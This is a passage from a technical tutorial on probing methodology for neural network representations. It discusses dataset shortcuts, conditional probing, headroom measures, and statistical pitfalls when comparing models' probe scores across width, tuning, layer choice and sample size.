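A simpler baseline skips the network and predicts the target from an easily described part of the input, as the lookup table does. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) looked for such shortcuts in 17 datasets used with edge probes. They counted the test items that a decoder could label from memory because the same word or phrase occurs in the training data with only one label. The share ranged from 3% for relations between nouns to 98% for one part-of-speech dataset. The highest figures are probably too high. Ray Choudhury and Kalra give 97% for the Penn Treebank, a newspaper corpus, but Zhang and Bowman's lookup table got 89.9% on it.

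Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the test sets. On the Penn Treebank, an MLP's accuracy on BERT fell from about 97% to 84%, while its accuracy on an untrained BERT fell from about 83% to 49%. The gap grew from 14 to 35 points. Some of this growth is automatic, because the filter removes the items that a decoder can get right by memorizing, but it also suggests that much of the untrained network's score came from repeated words. The untrained networks lost more than the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary probes can often tell trained from untrained encoders on the filtered data, without Voita and Titov's description lengths. Exceptions include a set of difficult pronouns, on which a linear probe got 48.4% with BERT and 49.7% with the untrained version.

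Shortcuts can also come from the way a researcher assembles the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (finding the best explanation), to the language model Qwen3-14B. A linear probe on layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark with its own topics and layout, so a probe that only recognised the benchmark would have scored as well. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. After they subtracted these predictions from the activations, a new probe got about 33.5%, which is no better than guessing.

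The experiment shows that the original 100% score was no evidence of separate reasoning modes. It doesn't show that the model represents all three types of reasoning alike. The benchmark and the type of reasoning coincide exactly, so subtracting everything linear about one also subtracts everything linear about the other. To test whether the model represents the types differently, a researcher would need problems of different types in the same format.

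Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, found the same danger in medical data. Linear probes on five encoders of EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) identified without error which of two datasets a recording came from. If all the patients had come from one dataset and all the healthy people from the other, a probe for the disease could have scored 100% without detecting it.

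### What a representation adds to a baseline

Subtracting the score of a baseline $b$ from the representation's score can mislead when the two contain different parts of the answer. Suppose the target is which of four vertical strips of a picture contains the ball. The baseline gives only which half of the picture the ball is in, and the representation gives only whether the ball is in the left or right strip of its half. Each provides 1 of the 2 bits, so the difference is zero, even though the two together determine the strip.

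*Conditional probing* avoids this by training one decoder on the baseline and another on the baseline joined to the representation:

$$\text{information added by } r = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid b) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid r, b).$$

In the example, this is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. The representation no longer scores lower for leaving out information the baseline already provides.

The method can test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's first layer does better than its second on parts of speech because it makes words easier to identify. Subtracting the score for ELMo's context-free word vectors gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which closed about half of the gap. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the word vectors don't provide also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For named entities and sentiment,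 both methods showed the same pattern across layers.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A conditional gain of 0.2 bits could be most of what a model could possibly add, or very little of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore adds an upper reference point. The researcher first declares some restricted information $O$ about the input $X$, such as the brightness of each side of the picture. The *floor* is the highest $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from $O$, and the *ceiling* is the highest that any predictor could reach from the whole input:

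$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \rho_X^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

As with the data processing inequality, no decoder on $r$ can score above the ceiling, except through sampling error. But a decoder can score below the floor if $r$ has lost some of $O$ or holds it in a form the decoder can't use.

The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor. Garg divides the part of the score above the floor by the headroom:

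$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_X^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 0.6 is a quarter of the way from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.9. It is 97% of the way from a floor of 0 to a ceiling of 0.62, which might be the values for the blurred pictures.

By the law of total variance, the headroom also measures how much the best prediction changes when the rest of the input becomes available:

$$(\rho_X^2 - \rho_O^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb E\big[(\mathbb E[Y \mid X] - \mathbb E[Y \mid O])^2\big].$$

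The rest of the input often matters because it reveals some hidden quantity. The headroom then shrinks if the target stops depending on that quantity, which raises the floor, or if the input stops revealing it, which lowers the ceiling.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effect also varies between studies with a hidden variance $\tau^2$, so the correct weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$. The decoder's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The restricted information was the 32 sampling variances, and the full input also included the estimates, whose scatter provides information about $\tau^2$. Because Garg wrote the program that generates the data, numerical integration gives the floor and the ceiling almost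 exactly.

Garg then tested the largest transformer on data where sampling noise made up much more of the total variance.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell even further. The estimates had become less informative about $\tau^2$, and the representation still captured about the same share of the information that remained. (The small rise in this share is within the spread across training runs.) Conditional probing alone would have wrongly suggested damage to the representation, because the gain over the sampling variances with linear decoders fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom, also measured with linear decoders, fell by almost the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

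The transformer as a whole still did worse after the shift. The error of its output rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal predictor that knows $\tau^2$, though some of that rise was unavoidable because $\tau^2$ had become harder to infer.

Floors also differ between real datasets. Decoders were trained on scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, to predict a measure of how precisely a gene's average activity can be estimated from the cells. They reached an $R^2$ of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The amount of sequencing per cell alone gave 0.60 on the first dataset but only 0.13 on the second, so scGPT recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

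### Published language-model probes

Garg also compared four well-known probing results with floors computed from the models' inputs. Most of these floors came from counts of short sequences of letters or words. The result for places is scored by $R^2$ and the others by accuracy.

| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places, Llama-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| World places, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
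| New York City places, Llama-2-7B | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| New York City places, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age, Llama-2-Chat | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

For world places, the probes clearly outperform a baseline that uses only spelling. The baseline predicts coordinates surprisingly well, but the probes close 70% to 77% of the gap between its score and a perfect one. In New York City, place names often include boroughs and numbers, and the baseline's score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Neither probe clearly beats it, so these scores are not evidence that the model contains a map of the city.

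Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's floor is based on who placed each disc and ignores the flips. The linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored below it. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original study did, but that study's linear probes also stayed below 0.80, at 0.76 to 0.79. When discs were instead labelled "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player who moves next, a linear probe reached 0.99, so the model does track the flips. The labels make such a difference because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn. Converting these labels into colours is another XOR problem, which a linear decoder can't solve.

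The probes for truth also did well when trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations. A decoder trained only on the wording of the number statements did no better than guessing on the translations. On the number statements themselves, however, wording alone was enough for 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's high score there would have been almost no evidence that the network represents truth.

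For users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, decoders given only the text scored 92% to 98%, about the same as the probes on Llama-2-Chat. The conversations came from language models playing users with those attributes, so the text contained clues by design. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users, but these scores can't show whether it does. The share of 0.11 for age means little because the headroom is only about 0.02.

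### How much depends on the declared floor?

The linear Othello probe's accuracy of 0.74 recovers 33% of the headroom if the floor uses only the move number and the position of the square. Adding the last few moves to the floor reduces this to 24%, and adding who placed each disc gives −30%, or −7% if the decoder for that last floor must also be linear. All of these figures are correct, but each measures what the probe adds to different information. Garg recommends declaring the restricted information before looking at any probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors of increasing strength.

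Errors in the reference points also matter. The formula can be rewritten as

$$U = 1 - \frac{\rho_X^2 - R^2}{\rho_X^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

If a score lies between the floor and the ceiling, setting either one too low increases $U$. In the experiment with the 32 studies, the true ceiling was 0.82, but the best linear decoder on the full input reached only 0.63. A linear decoder on the transformer had an $R^2$ of 0.60, so with 0.63 as the ceiling it seemed to recover 95% of the headroom. With the true ceiling, the share would have been about 73%.

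The true ceiling is rarely known outside simulations. Predicting a city's coordinates from its name takes knowledge that no decoder could learn from the probe's training data, so Garg sets the ceiling for the language models to 1. This can only lower a positive share. But a better decoder might extract more from the same text, in which case the floors are too low and the shares too high. The shares for the language models are therefore approximate. The simplest check is whether the probe beats the floor, which doesn't require a ceiling.

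### Which reference points can two models share?

The floor and the ceiling depend on the inputs, the target and the decoders used to estimate them, but not on the model. Two models that receive the same inputs can therefore share both, and the difference between their shares is

$$U_A - U_B = \frac{R_A^2 - R_B^2}{\rho_X^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

Dividing by the same headroom doesn't change which model comes first, though it can change how we interpret the lead. Llama-2-70B leads Llama-2-7B by 0.14 on New York City places, but even the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error. Its lead may therefore come from making better use of the borough names and numbers rather than from having a better map of the city.

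If one model receives sharper pictures or longer texts than the other, each model needs its own ceiling. *Conditional probing* used each model's own word vectors as the baseline, and these also differ between models. Conditioning on the same description of the input for both models gives a better comparison. Control tasks, however, have to be repeated on each representation.

Each model also needs its own random encoder, because an untrained network's score depends on its architecture and width. Zare's five EEG encoders could share a baseline of simple features, such as the strength of different brain rhythms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these features scored 0.734 at distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, while the five encoders scored 0.527 to 0.677. But measuring what training contributed to one of the encoders, REVE, required an untrained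 copy of REVE. The untrained copy scored 0.667 on this task and the trained one 0.570. The trained copy did better at detecting epileptic seizures, scoring 0.793 compared with 0.691.

Subtracting each model's random baseline can also reverse a ranking. Suppose decoders score 0.80 on model A and 0.78 on model B, but 0.75 and 0.50 on the untrained versions. Training added far more accessible information to B, but A still has slightly more of it, so A is the better choice for someone who only wants to locate the ball.

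## What can make scores from the same decoder incomparable?

In the ball example, a linear decoder has 769 adjustable numbers on model A and 1,025 on model B. Training settings that suit one representation may also be less suitable for the other. Both differences can change the models' scores even if their representations contain the same information.

### Width

The *width* of a representation is the number of entries in it. At width $d$, a linear decoder has $d$ weights and a constant, and it can fit any targets for $d+1$ training examples in general position (with no coincidences such as three points on one line). If each representation, followed by a 1, is a row of a square matrix $M$, then general position means that $M$ is invertible, so the weights and constant in $M^{-1}y$ reproduce the targets $y$ exactly.

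With 3,000 examples, a linear decoder can fit any labels, even random ones, on a model of width 4,096, but it can almost never fit random labels on a model of width 768. Thomas Cover proved that the share of all two-category labellings of $N$ points that a linear decoder can fit equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ coin tosses, where $d$ is the model's width. For at most 768 heads in 2,999 tosses, this probability is less than 1 in $10^{160}$. The 3,000 examples therefore narrow down the decoder a great deal for the narrower model. For the wider one, infinitely many decoders fit perfectly, and the penalty or the training method determines which one is chosen.

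Testing on new pictures exposes overfitting, but it doesn't make the comparison fair, because the wider model's decoder usually falls further short of the best linear decoder. The shortfall has an exact formula in a simple case. If the entries and the target are jointly normal with mean zero, and the decoder is an ordinary least-squares fit without a constant, then

$$\mathbb E[\text{test error}] = \frac{N-1}{N-d-1} \times \text{error of the best linear decoder}.$$

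Suppose the best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0.8 on each of three models, and there are 3,000 training examples.

| Width | Error multiplied by | Expected $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| 768 | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| 2,048 | 3.15 | 0.37 |

All three models have the same linearly usable information about the target. A well-chosen penalty on large weights reduces the differences in their scores but usually doesn't remove them.

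A small dataset gave a misleading comparison in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026). These models turn a description such as "a person jumps forward" into an animated body by cleaning up noise over many steps, and each step also produces an estimate of the finished motion. The target was the body's balance in the finished motion. In a pilot study with 52 training prompts, a single number, the balance calculated from the estimate, predicted the target with an $R^2$ of 0.832, while a linear decoder on the 512 numbers of the best layer reached 0.814. With more data, the layer overtook the single number somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts. The pilot's test set of 12 prompts was also too small to settle which was ahead. Repeating a comparison with several sizes of training set shows whether a lead is stable.

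Decoders that use products of entries grow even faster with width. A full degree-2 decoder has over 13 million coefficients at width 5,120. Lee and Kondor could train one only at width 512, where training took 44 minutes, compared with 38 seconds for a linear decoder.

Researchers can project the wider representation down to the width of the narrower one, but this may discard information about the target. If the entries are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the target is a weighted sum of them, a random projection from $d$ to $k$ dimensions lowers the best linear $R^2$ from 1 to $k/d$ on average. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 768 would lower it to 0.19, while a model that is already 768 wide loses nothing. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) instead keeps the directions in which the representations vary most, which helps only if the target lies along them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*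 (2026), which trains probes on language models' reasoning, uses PCA to reduce 10,752 numbers to 128. These keep 52.7% of the variance, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the information about the target survived. Based on the formula above, researchers could instead pad the narrower representation with entries of random noise. The decoder then has the same number of inputs for both models, and neither representation loses any information.

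Width matters less when the target is easy. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trained logistic probes on a language model and on smaller models trained to imitate it, with widths of 128, 768 and 1,024. The probes had 3,200 training texts for each of six properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. Their accuracy changed by only 1.27 points on average between the original model and its imitators.

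### Scale and the penalty

Suppose two representations are identical except that one is $c$ times as large. Ridge regression on the larger one minimises

$$\lVert Y - cXW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = \lVert Y - XV \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c^2} \lVert V \rVert^2, \qquad V = cW.$$

If two representations differ only in scale, with one $c$ times as large as the other, a penalty of $\lambda$ on the larger has the same effect as a penalty of $\lambda/c^2$ on the smaller. For example, if $c$ is 10, a penalty of 100 on the larger works like a penalty of 1 on the smaller. The same is true for logistic regression.

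Standardizing each entry removes differences in scale, but a fixed penalty on the decoder's squared weights still affects models of different widths differently. If a model stores every number $m$ times, the decoder can split each weight $w$ into $m$ weights of $w/m$. Their squares add up to $w^2/m$, so the penalty is effectively $m$ times weaker, even though the copies add no information.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) detects false answers from language models by applying the logit lens at every layer and measuring the entropy of the resulting word predictions. The full method uses three entropies per layer, taken from the attention output, the feedforward output and the running vector. To rule out an effect of width, Yang and colleagues also tested three copies of the running vector's entropy. The copies did no better than the single entropy, while the three different entropies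 did better in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, copying an entry only weakens the penalty on a linear decoder and doesn't let it fit any more labellings, so this control was unlikely to reveal overfitting. Their other control is more convincing. They compressed the three entropies to one number per layer, and the advantage remained.

The general remedy is to choose the penalty separately for each model on validation data, from a range wide enough that the best value isn't at either end.

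### Unequal tuning

The effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also depends on the representation's scale. With plain gradient descent from zero weights, multiplying the representation by $c$ changes the predictions at every step exactly as multiplying the learning rate by $c^2$ would. After the same number of steps with the same learning rate, a decoder trained on one representation may therefore have converged while a decoder trained on a rescaled copy has barely started or has diverged.

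Ghorbani set out to show that the layers of motion models hold physical information that the models' own estimates lack, but the layers' advantage disappeared when the decoders for both were tuned in the same way. In the usual comparison, made a fifth of the way through the process, a linear decoder predicted balance with an $R^2$ of 0.838 from the best layer and 0.723 from the estimate's 263 numbers. Calculating balance directly from the estimate gave 0.783. Ghorbani then tried the same range of penalties and MLPs on both representations and chose among them on held-out prompts. This time the estimate scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863, and a decoder given both did no better than one given the estimate alone. The estimate's decoder had also received physical quantities calculated from the estimate, and without these the estimate only tied with the layer.

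To check that the method could detect a small advantage, Ghorbani planted a faint signal about balance in the layer's activations, strong enough to raise $R^2$ by 0.005, and the method detected it. The method also found one real advantage for the layers, in predicting how fast jumping bodies fall. Adding a layer to the estimate raised $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.43.

For balance, the estimate's lead over the layer shrank from 0.060 with 100 training prompts to 0.026 with 200, so a much larger dataset might eliminate it. For the fall rate, the layer's lead shrank from 0.113 with 50 prompts to 0.076 with 100, then stayed there with more data.

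Unequal tuning affects fine-tuned models too. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared five public models of EEG recordings and one of their own. They fine-tuned all six with one shared schedule, then chose the learning rate separately for each model in 15 combinations of model and dataset. The scores changed by −0.019 to +0.148, with an average gain of 0.031. They therefore recommend treating scores from shared settings as a lower limit for each model, not as a ranking.

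### Pooling and tokenization

Two models can divide the same input into very different numbers of tokens. For a stretch of DNA with 600 letters, a model with one token per letter computes 600 vectors, and a model with six-letter tokens computes 100. Suppose that in each model, one vector contains the answer and the others contain independent noise. Averaging $T$ vectors shrinks the signal by a factor of $T$ but the noise only by about $\sqrt T$, so the first model's signal-to-noise ratio is about $\sqrt 6 \approx 2.4$ times lower. Real networks pass information between tokens, so the effect may be much smaller, but it will generally differ between the two models.

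Special tokens can also make scores incomparable. The last token may be a word in one model and an end-of-text marker in another, and only some models have a class token. Software that processes texts in batches also pads the short ones with empty tokens, which should not be included in the average. MDM, one of the two motion models that Ghorbani studied, has a special token for the text prompt, which the decoders normally didn't receive. Leaving it out did little harm on the version of MDM that Ghorbani checked, where adding it improved the scores for balance, flight and floating by at most 0.004.

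The effect of the pooling method is hard to predict. With the image encoder MAE, an attentive probe scored about 8 points higher than a linear probe on averaged vectors. But Jeon and colleagues found that with two of the EEG models, a trained attention-pooling layer scored 0.007 to 0.069 below the plain average on all three datasets they tried. The safest approach is to try several kinds of pooling on every model and choose on validation data. If the target belongs to a particular part of the input, the researcher can instead average only the tokens that cover that part.

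### Comparing layers at the same relative depth

Models also differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare them at the same relative depth, such as layer 12 of 24 with layer 16 of 32. This isn't a fair comparison, because models don't all process information at the same pace. Yang and colleagues tested how well the entropy at each single layer detected false answers in three language models. The best layer ranged from an early one to nearly the last, depending on the model and the dataset.

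Comparing models by their last layers is also unfair. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed GPT-2 Small and BERT for signs of social bias in text. In its harder setting, the last layer was never the best, and the first or second layer was best in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. Using the best layer instead of the last raised scores by 0.9 to 6.0 points. BERT gained more than GPT-2, so comparing last layers would have understated BERT.

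Scores from two diffusion models can also be incomparable when both are taken after the same share of steps, because the models may remove noise on different schedules. Ghorbani compared the motion models MDM and MotionDiffuse after 20% of their steps, when the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.10 in MDM and only 0.002 in MotionDiffuse. After 60% of its steps, MotionDiffuse reached a ratio of 0.24, and adding a layer improved the prediction of the fall rate by 0.007. For MDM, the improvement was 0.077 at a ratio of 0.10 and 0.043 at 0.52. Matching the models by noise instead of by steps made the difference between them larger.

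### Choosing the best layer on the test set

If there is no fair way to match layers, the researcher can probe every layer of each model and compare the best ones, chosen without using the test set. Suppose one model has 12 layers and another has 32, the decoder's true accuracy is 80% on every layer of both, and the test set has 500 pictures. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the layer with the highest test accuracy would score 2.9 points too high on average in the 12-layer model and 3.7 points too high in the 32-layer model. The deeper model would appear better only because it has more layers to choose from. In practice, all layers are tested on the same pictures, which makes their errors similar and the bias smaller.

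Jeon and colleagues measured how much choosing a layer by its test score raises the result, in 36 cases covering six EEG models, trained and untrained, on three datasets. The result was 0.034 higher on average than when they chose the layer on validation data, and 0.191 higher in one case. In 9 of the 36 cases, a middle layer seemed to beat the last one when they chose on test data but did worse than the last one when they chose on validation data. Some of these datasets have few patients, so the validation data can also lead to a poor choice of layer. This lowers the score of the layer chosen on validation data, so not all of the 0.034 comes from luck on the test set.

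The bias was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026). Its preliminary runs probed every fourth layer and reported the best, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. The final version probes twelve evenly spaced layers in every model and chooses the layer on different data from the data it reports. Choosing the layer on the reported data instead made a difference of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and the difference was mostly not larger for deeper models. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, dropped an older experiment because its layer had been chosen for scoring best on the test data.

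*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cross-validation to avoid the problem. It divides the training data into five parts. For each of 32 layers, it trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been tested on. It then chooses the earliest layer with the best average.

The rule for choosing which layer to probe can change a conclusion, even when it uses no test data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in four styles of writing, including textbook style, and measured how much worse the probes did on the other styles, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap was 0.095 when each style could have its own layer, and 0.160 when the layer was chosen using textbook style alone. The second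 figure is closer to what a user would experience if new styles appeared after the probe was in use.

### GENEB

*GENEB* fixes all these choices in advance and applies them to 40 models of DNA, which have 2 million to 7 billion parameters. It reports that published models had been nearly impossible to compare because each was tested with its own tasks and procedures. *GENEB* tests every model on the same 100 tasks in 13 categories, such as finding promoters, splice sites or chemical marks on DNA.

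GENEB always freezes the model, averages its token vectors and trains a logistic regression with at most 1,000 iterations. It averages the results over five random seeds and caps datasets at 100,000 sequences, beyond which one model's scores had stopped changing. The score is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions even if one class is much more common than the others. For the overall score, GENEB averages the scores within each of 13 task categories and then averages those 13 results.

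In GENEB, GENERator-Eukaryote-3B had the highest overall score, 0.605, but no model came first on more than 20 of the 100 tasks, and 16 models came first on at least one. Enformer scored 0.549 overall but led in three categories, including the binding of proteins that switch genes on and off, where it scored 0.698. Evo-1-131K was among the weakest models despite its 7 billion parameters. It was trained on the DNA of bacteria and similar organisms, while 12 of the 13 categories concern plants, animals and fungi. Larger models generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.573 between size and score. But among the 36 models trained on suitable data, there were 25 pairs in which a model beat one at least five times its size.

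The amount of labelled data changed both the scores and the rankings. The average score over all models was 0.488 with all the training data, 0.253 with ten examples per class and 0.106 with one. In 8 of the 13 categories, the model that came first with ten examples per class was different from the one that came first with all the data. At telling genes' coding regions from other DNA, the large GENERator model led the much smaller MutBERT by 0.904 to 0.894 with all the data, but trailed it by 0.694 to 0.748 with ten examples per class. Most of the models whose scores dropped least had scored poorly even with all the data.

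Eleven of these models ranked much the same with an MLP as with a linear probe. The rank correlation between their average scores with the two decoders was 0.973, which corresponds to three adjacent pairs of models swapping ranks. In one of these swaps, HyenaDNA, which gained the most from the MLP (0.052), moved just ahead of GROVER.

The strength of the penalty mattered more. An appendix reports results for five strengths, from very strong to very weak, using the same 11 models and one task from each category.

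| Training data | Average rank correlation between settings | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| One example per class | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Ten examples per class | 0.805 | 0.582 |
| All | 0.766 | 0.436 |

The high agreement with one example per class is weaker evidence than it seems. In a task with two classes, the weights then always point from one example to the other, and the boundary lies halfway between them. The penalty changes how confident the predictions are, but not which class the decoder picks, and MCC depends only on the picks. (This assumes that the penalty leaves the constant alone, as it usually does.)

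GENEB concludes that its rankings are stable for typical settings, since neighbouring settings mostly produce similar rankings. But some models are far more sensitive to the setting than others. With all the data, GenomeOcean-500M stayed between 0.523 and 0.537, while LucaOne ranged from 0.415 to 0.614. Under the standard procedure, LucaOne averaged 0.573 on these 13 tasks, behind the leading GENERator model's 0.605. If each model had its own best setting, LucaOne would lead by 0.614 to 0.603. Both of these scores are slightly too high because each is the best of five test scores, but the fixed penalty may have kept LucaOne out of first place. A fixed protocol makes scores reproducible, but it doesn't ensure that the decoder extracts the same share of the accessible information from every model.

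### Refitting a probe or keeping it fixed

Researchers often follow one model through training by probing saved copies of it, called *checkpoints*. They can train a new probe on each checkpoint, or train one probe on the first checkpoint and apply it to all the others. Suppose the ball's column is in the first entry of the representation at the first checkpoint, and further training moves it to the second entry. The old probe then fails, while a newly trained one works as well as before.

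Ravulapalli and Chadha compared fixed and refitted probes on a language model during reinforcement learning on coding problems. Each prompt assigned a task to each of several names, added distracting words, and then asked for one name's task. The probe had to predict the correct task from the model's vector at the end of the prompt. Its accuracy on the original model was 0.864. By the last checkpoint, the fixed probe's accuracy had fallen to 0.714, while a probe refitted to that checkpoint reached 0.792.

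About half of the fixed probe's decline therefore came from changes that a new linear probe could adapt to. The remaining 0.072 may mean that the model lost information or that it now holds the information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't claim to distinguish between these explanations. Their other tests on the same training run found no clear trend in refitted probes, so the remaining decline is also less certain.

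To compare how much accessible information two checkpoints contain, a researcher should refit the probe on each one. A fixed probe's score is useful for checking whether a probe used to monitor a model will still work after an update. A fixed probe can rarely be used across two separately trained models, because the entries of their representations don't correspond.

### Seeds

Even with fair settings, a small lead in score may be due to chance, and each source of chance needs its own repeated runs. Logistic regression on fixed data gives the same answer every time, so running it with five seeds gives a spread of zero, which doesn't measure reliability. Jeon and colleagues report such results as single numbers without error bars. On their other datasets, each seed also drew a new split of the patients, so the spread included differences between patients. An MLP also needs to be trained from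 several random starts.

None of these repetitions accounts for chance in the training of the model itself. That doesn't matter for choosing between two finished models, but a claim that one training method is better than another requires several models trained with each method. Jeon and colleagues found that even two untrained copies of the same network, with different random weights, differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115.

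Resampling the test data doesn't show how much a score varies when the decoders are retrained. Ghorbani measured how much a layer of MotionDiffuse added to the prediction of fall rates. The gain was 0.025, and resampling the test prompts gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.047, which excludes zero. Ghorbani then retrained the decoders twice with different validation prompts and starting weights, and the gain was 0.022 the first time and exactly 0 the second.

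A study with many comparisons will also produce some apparent differences by chance. Jeon and colleagues compared trained and untrained starting points for fine-tuning in 30 combinations of model and dataset. In nine, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. After a standard correction for the number of comparisons, five still differed significantly.

### Paired tests

Two decoders tested on the same pictures often make the same mistakes, and a test that takes this into account can detect smaller differences. *McNemar's test* uses only the cases in which exactly one of the decoders is right. If $n_{10}$ counts the cases that only the decoder on A gets right, and $n_{01}$ those that only the decoder on B gets right, the test statistic is

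$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n_{10} + n_{01}},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose the decoder on A gets 850 of 1,000 test pictures right and the decoder on B gets 820. If we treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of pictures, the 3-point lead would be only 1.8 standard errors, which isn't significant. But if only the decoder on A is right on 60 pictures and only the decoder on B is right on 30, $\chi^2 = 30^2/90 = 10$, which is clearly significant. If those counts are 150 and 120, the lead is the same but $\chi^2$ is only 3.3.

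The test assumes that the cases are independent. Frames from the same video aren't, so the researcher should resample whole videos rather than single frames, as Ghorbani did with prompts.

### How much data does a comparison need?

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Let $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ be the shares of cases that only A's or only B's decoder gets right. The number of test cases needed for McNemar's test at the 5% level is roughly

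$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_{10} + p_{01}}{(p_{10} - p_{01})^2}.$$

This gives about 785 pictures for shares of 6% and 3%, as in the example, and about 5,500 for shares of 4% and 3%. Detecting a small lead between similar models therefore requires a large test set.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to estimate the size of the training set as well. Their method starts with a small pilot study and takes half the difference in accuracy between the two probes as the permitted error $\varepsilon$. A general bound from learning theory then gives the number of training examples,

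$$n = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2\lvert\mathcal F\rvert}{\delta},$$

where $\lvert\mathcal F\rvert$ is the number of decoders in the family and $\delta$, which they set to $10^{-8}$, is the permitted probability of a larger error.

Zhu and colleagues count the possible decoders incorrectly. A linear decoder on 768 numbers has 769 parameters, and a computer typically stores each as one of $2^{32}$ values, so there are $(2^{32})^{769}$ possible decoders. Their formula uses $2^{32} \times 769$ instead. In one of their examples, the pilot difference was 0.131 and the formula recommended about 22,000 training examples, but the correct count gives about 7.9 million. The bound is therefore of little practical use, and their recommendations lack the guarantee it was meant to provide.

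Their experiments are more helpful because they estimated power directly. They drew many random samples from the test results, applied McNemar's test to each, and counted how often it found a difference. In the example just mentioned, they compared BERT with a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled sentences, and 256 test sentences with 1,024 training sentences were enough. When they compared how well a probe recognised a sentence's tense from BERT and from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, 1,024 test sentences were too few to detect the difference, but 4,096 were enough. Even 16,384 test sentences were too few to distinguish a linear probe from a small MLP when both used BERT to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The two probes' accuracies differed by only about one point.

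## What changes when the decoder produces images or text?

A probe tests only the target the researcher chose. Someone who decodes the ball's column from models A and B learns nothing about the ball's shadow or the colour of the background, and may never think of testing them. Training the decoder to reconstruct the whole input avoids this choice. The researcher can then inspect the resulting image or text for anything of interest.

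### From a representation back to a picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this without training a decoder. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the network's representation of the picture came close to a given representation $r_0$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x) - r_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

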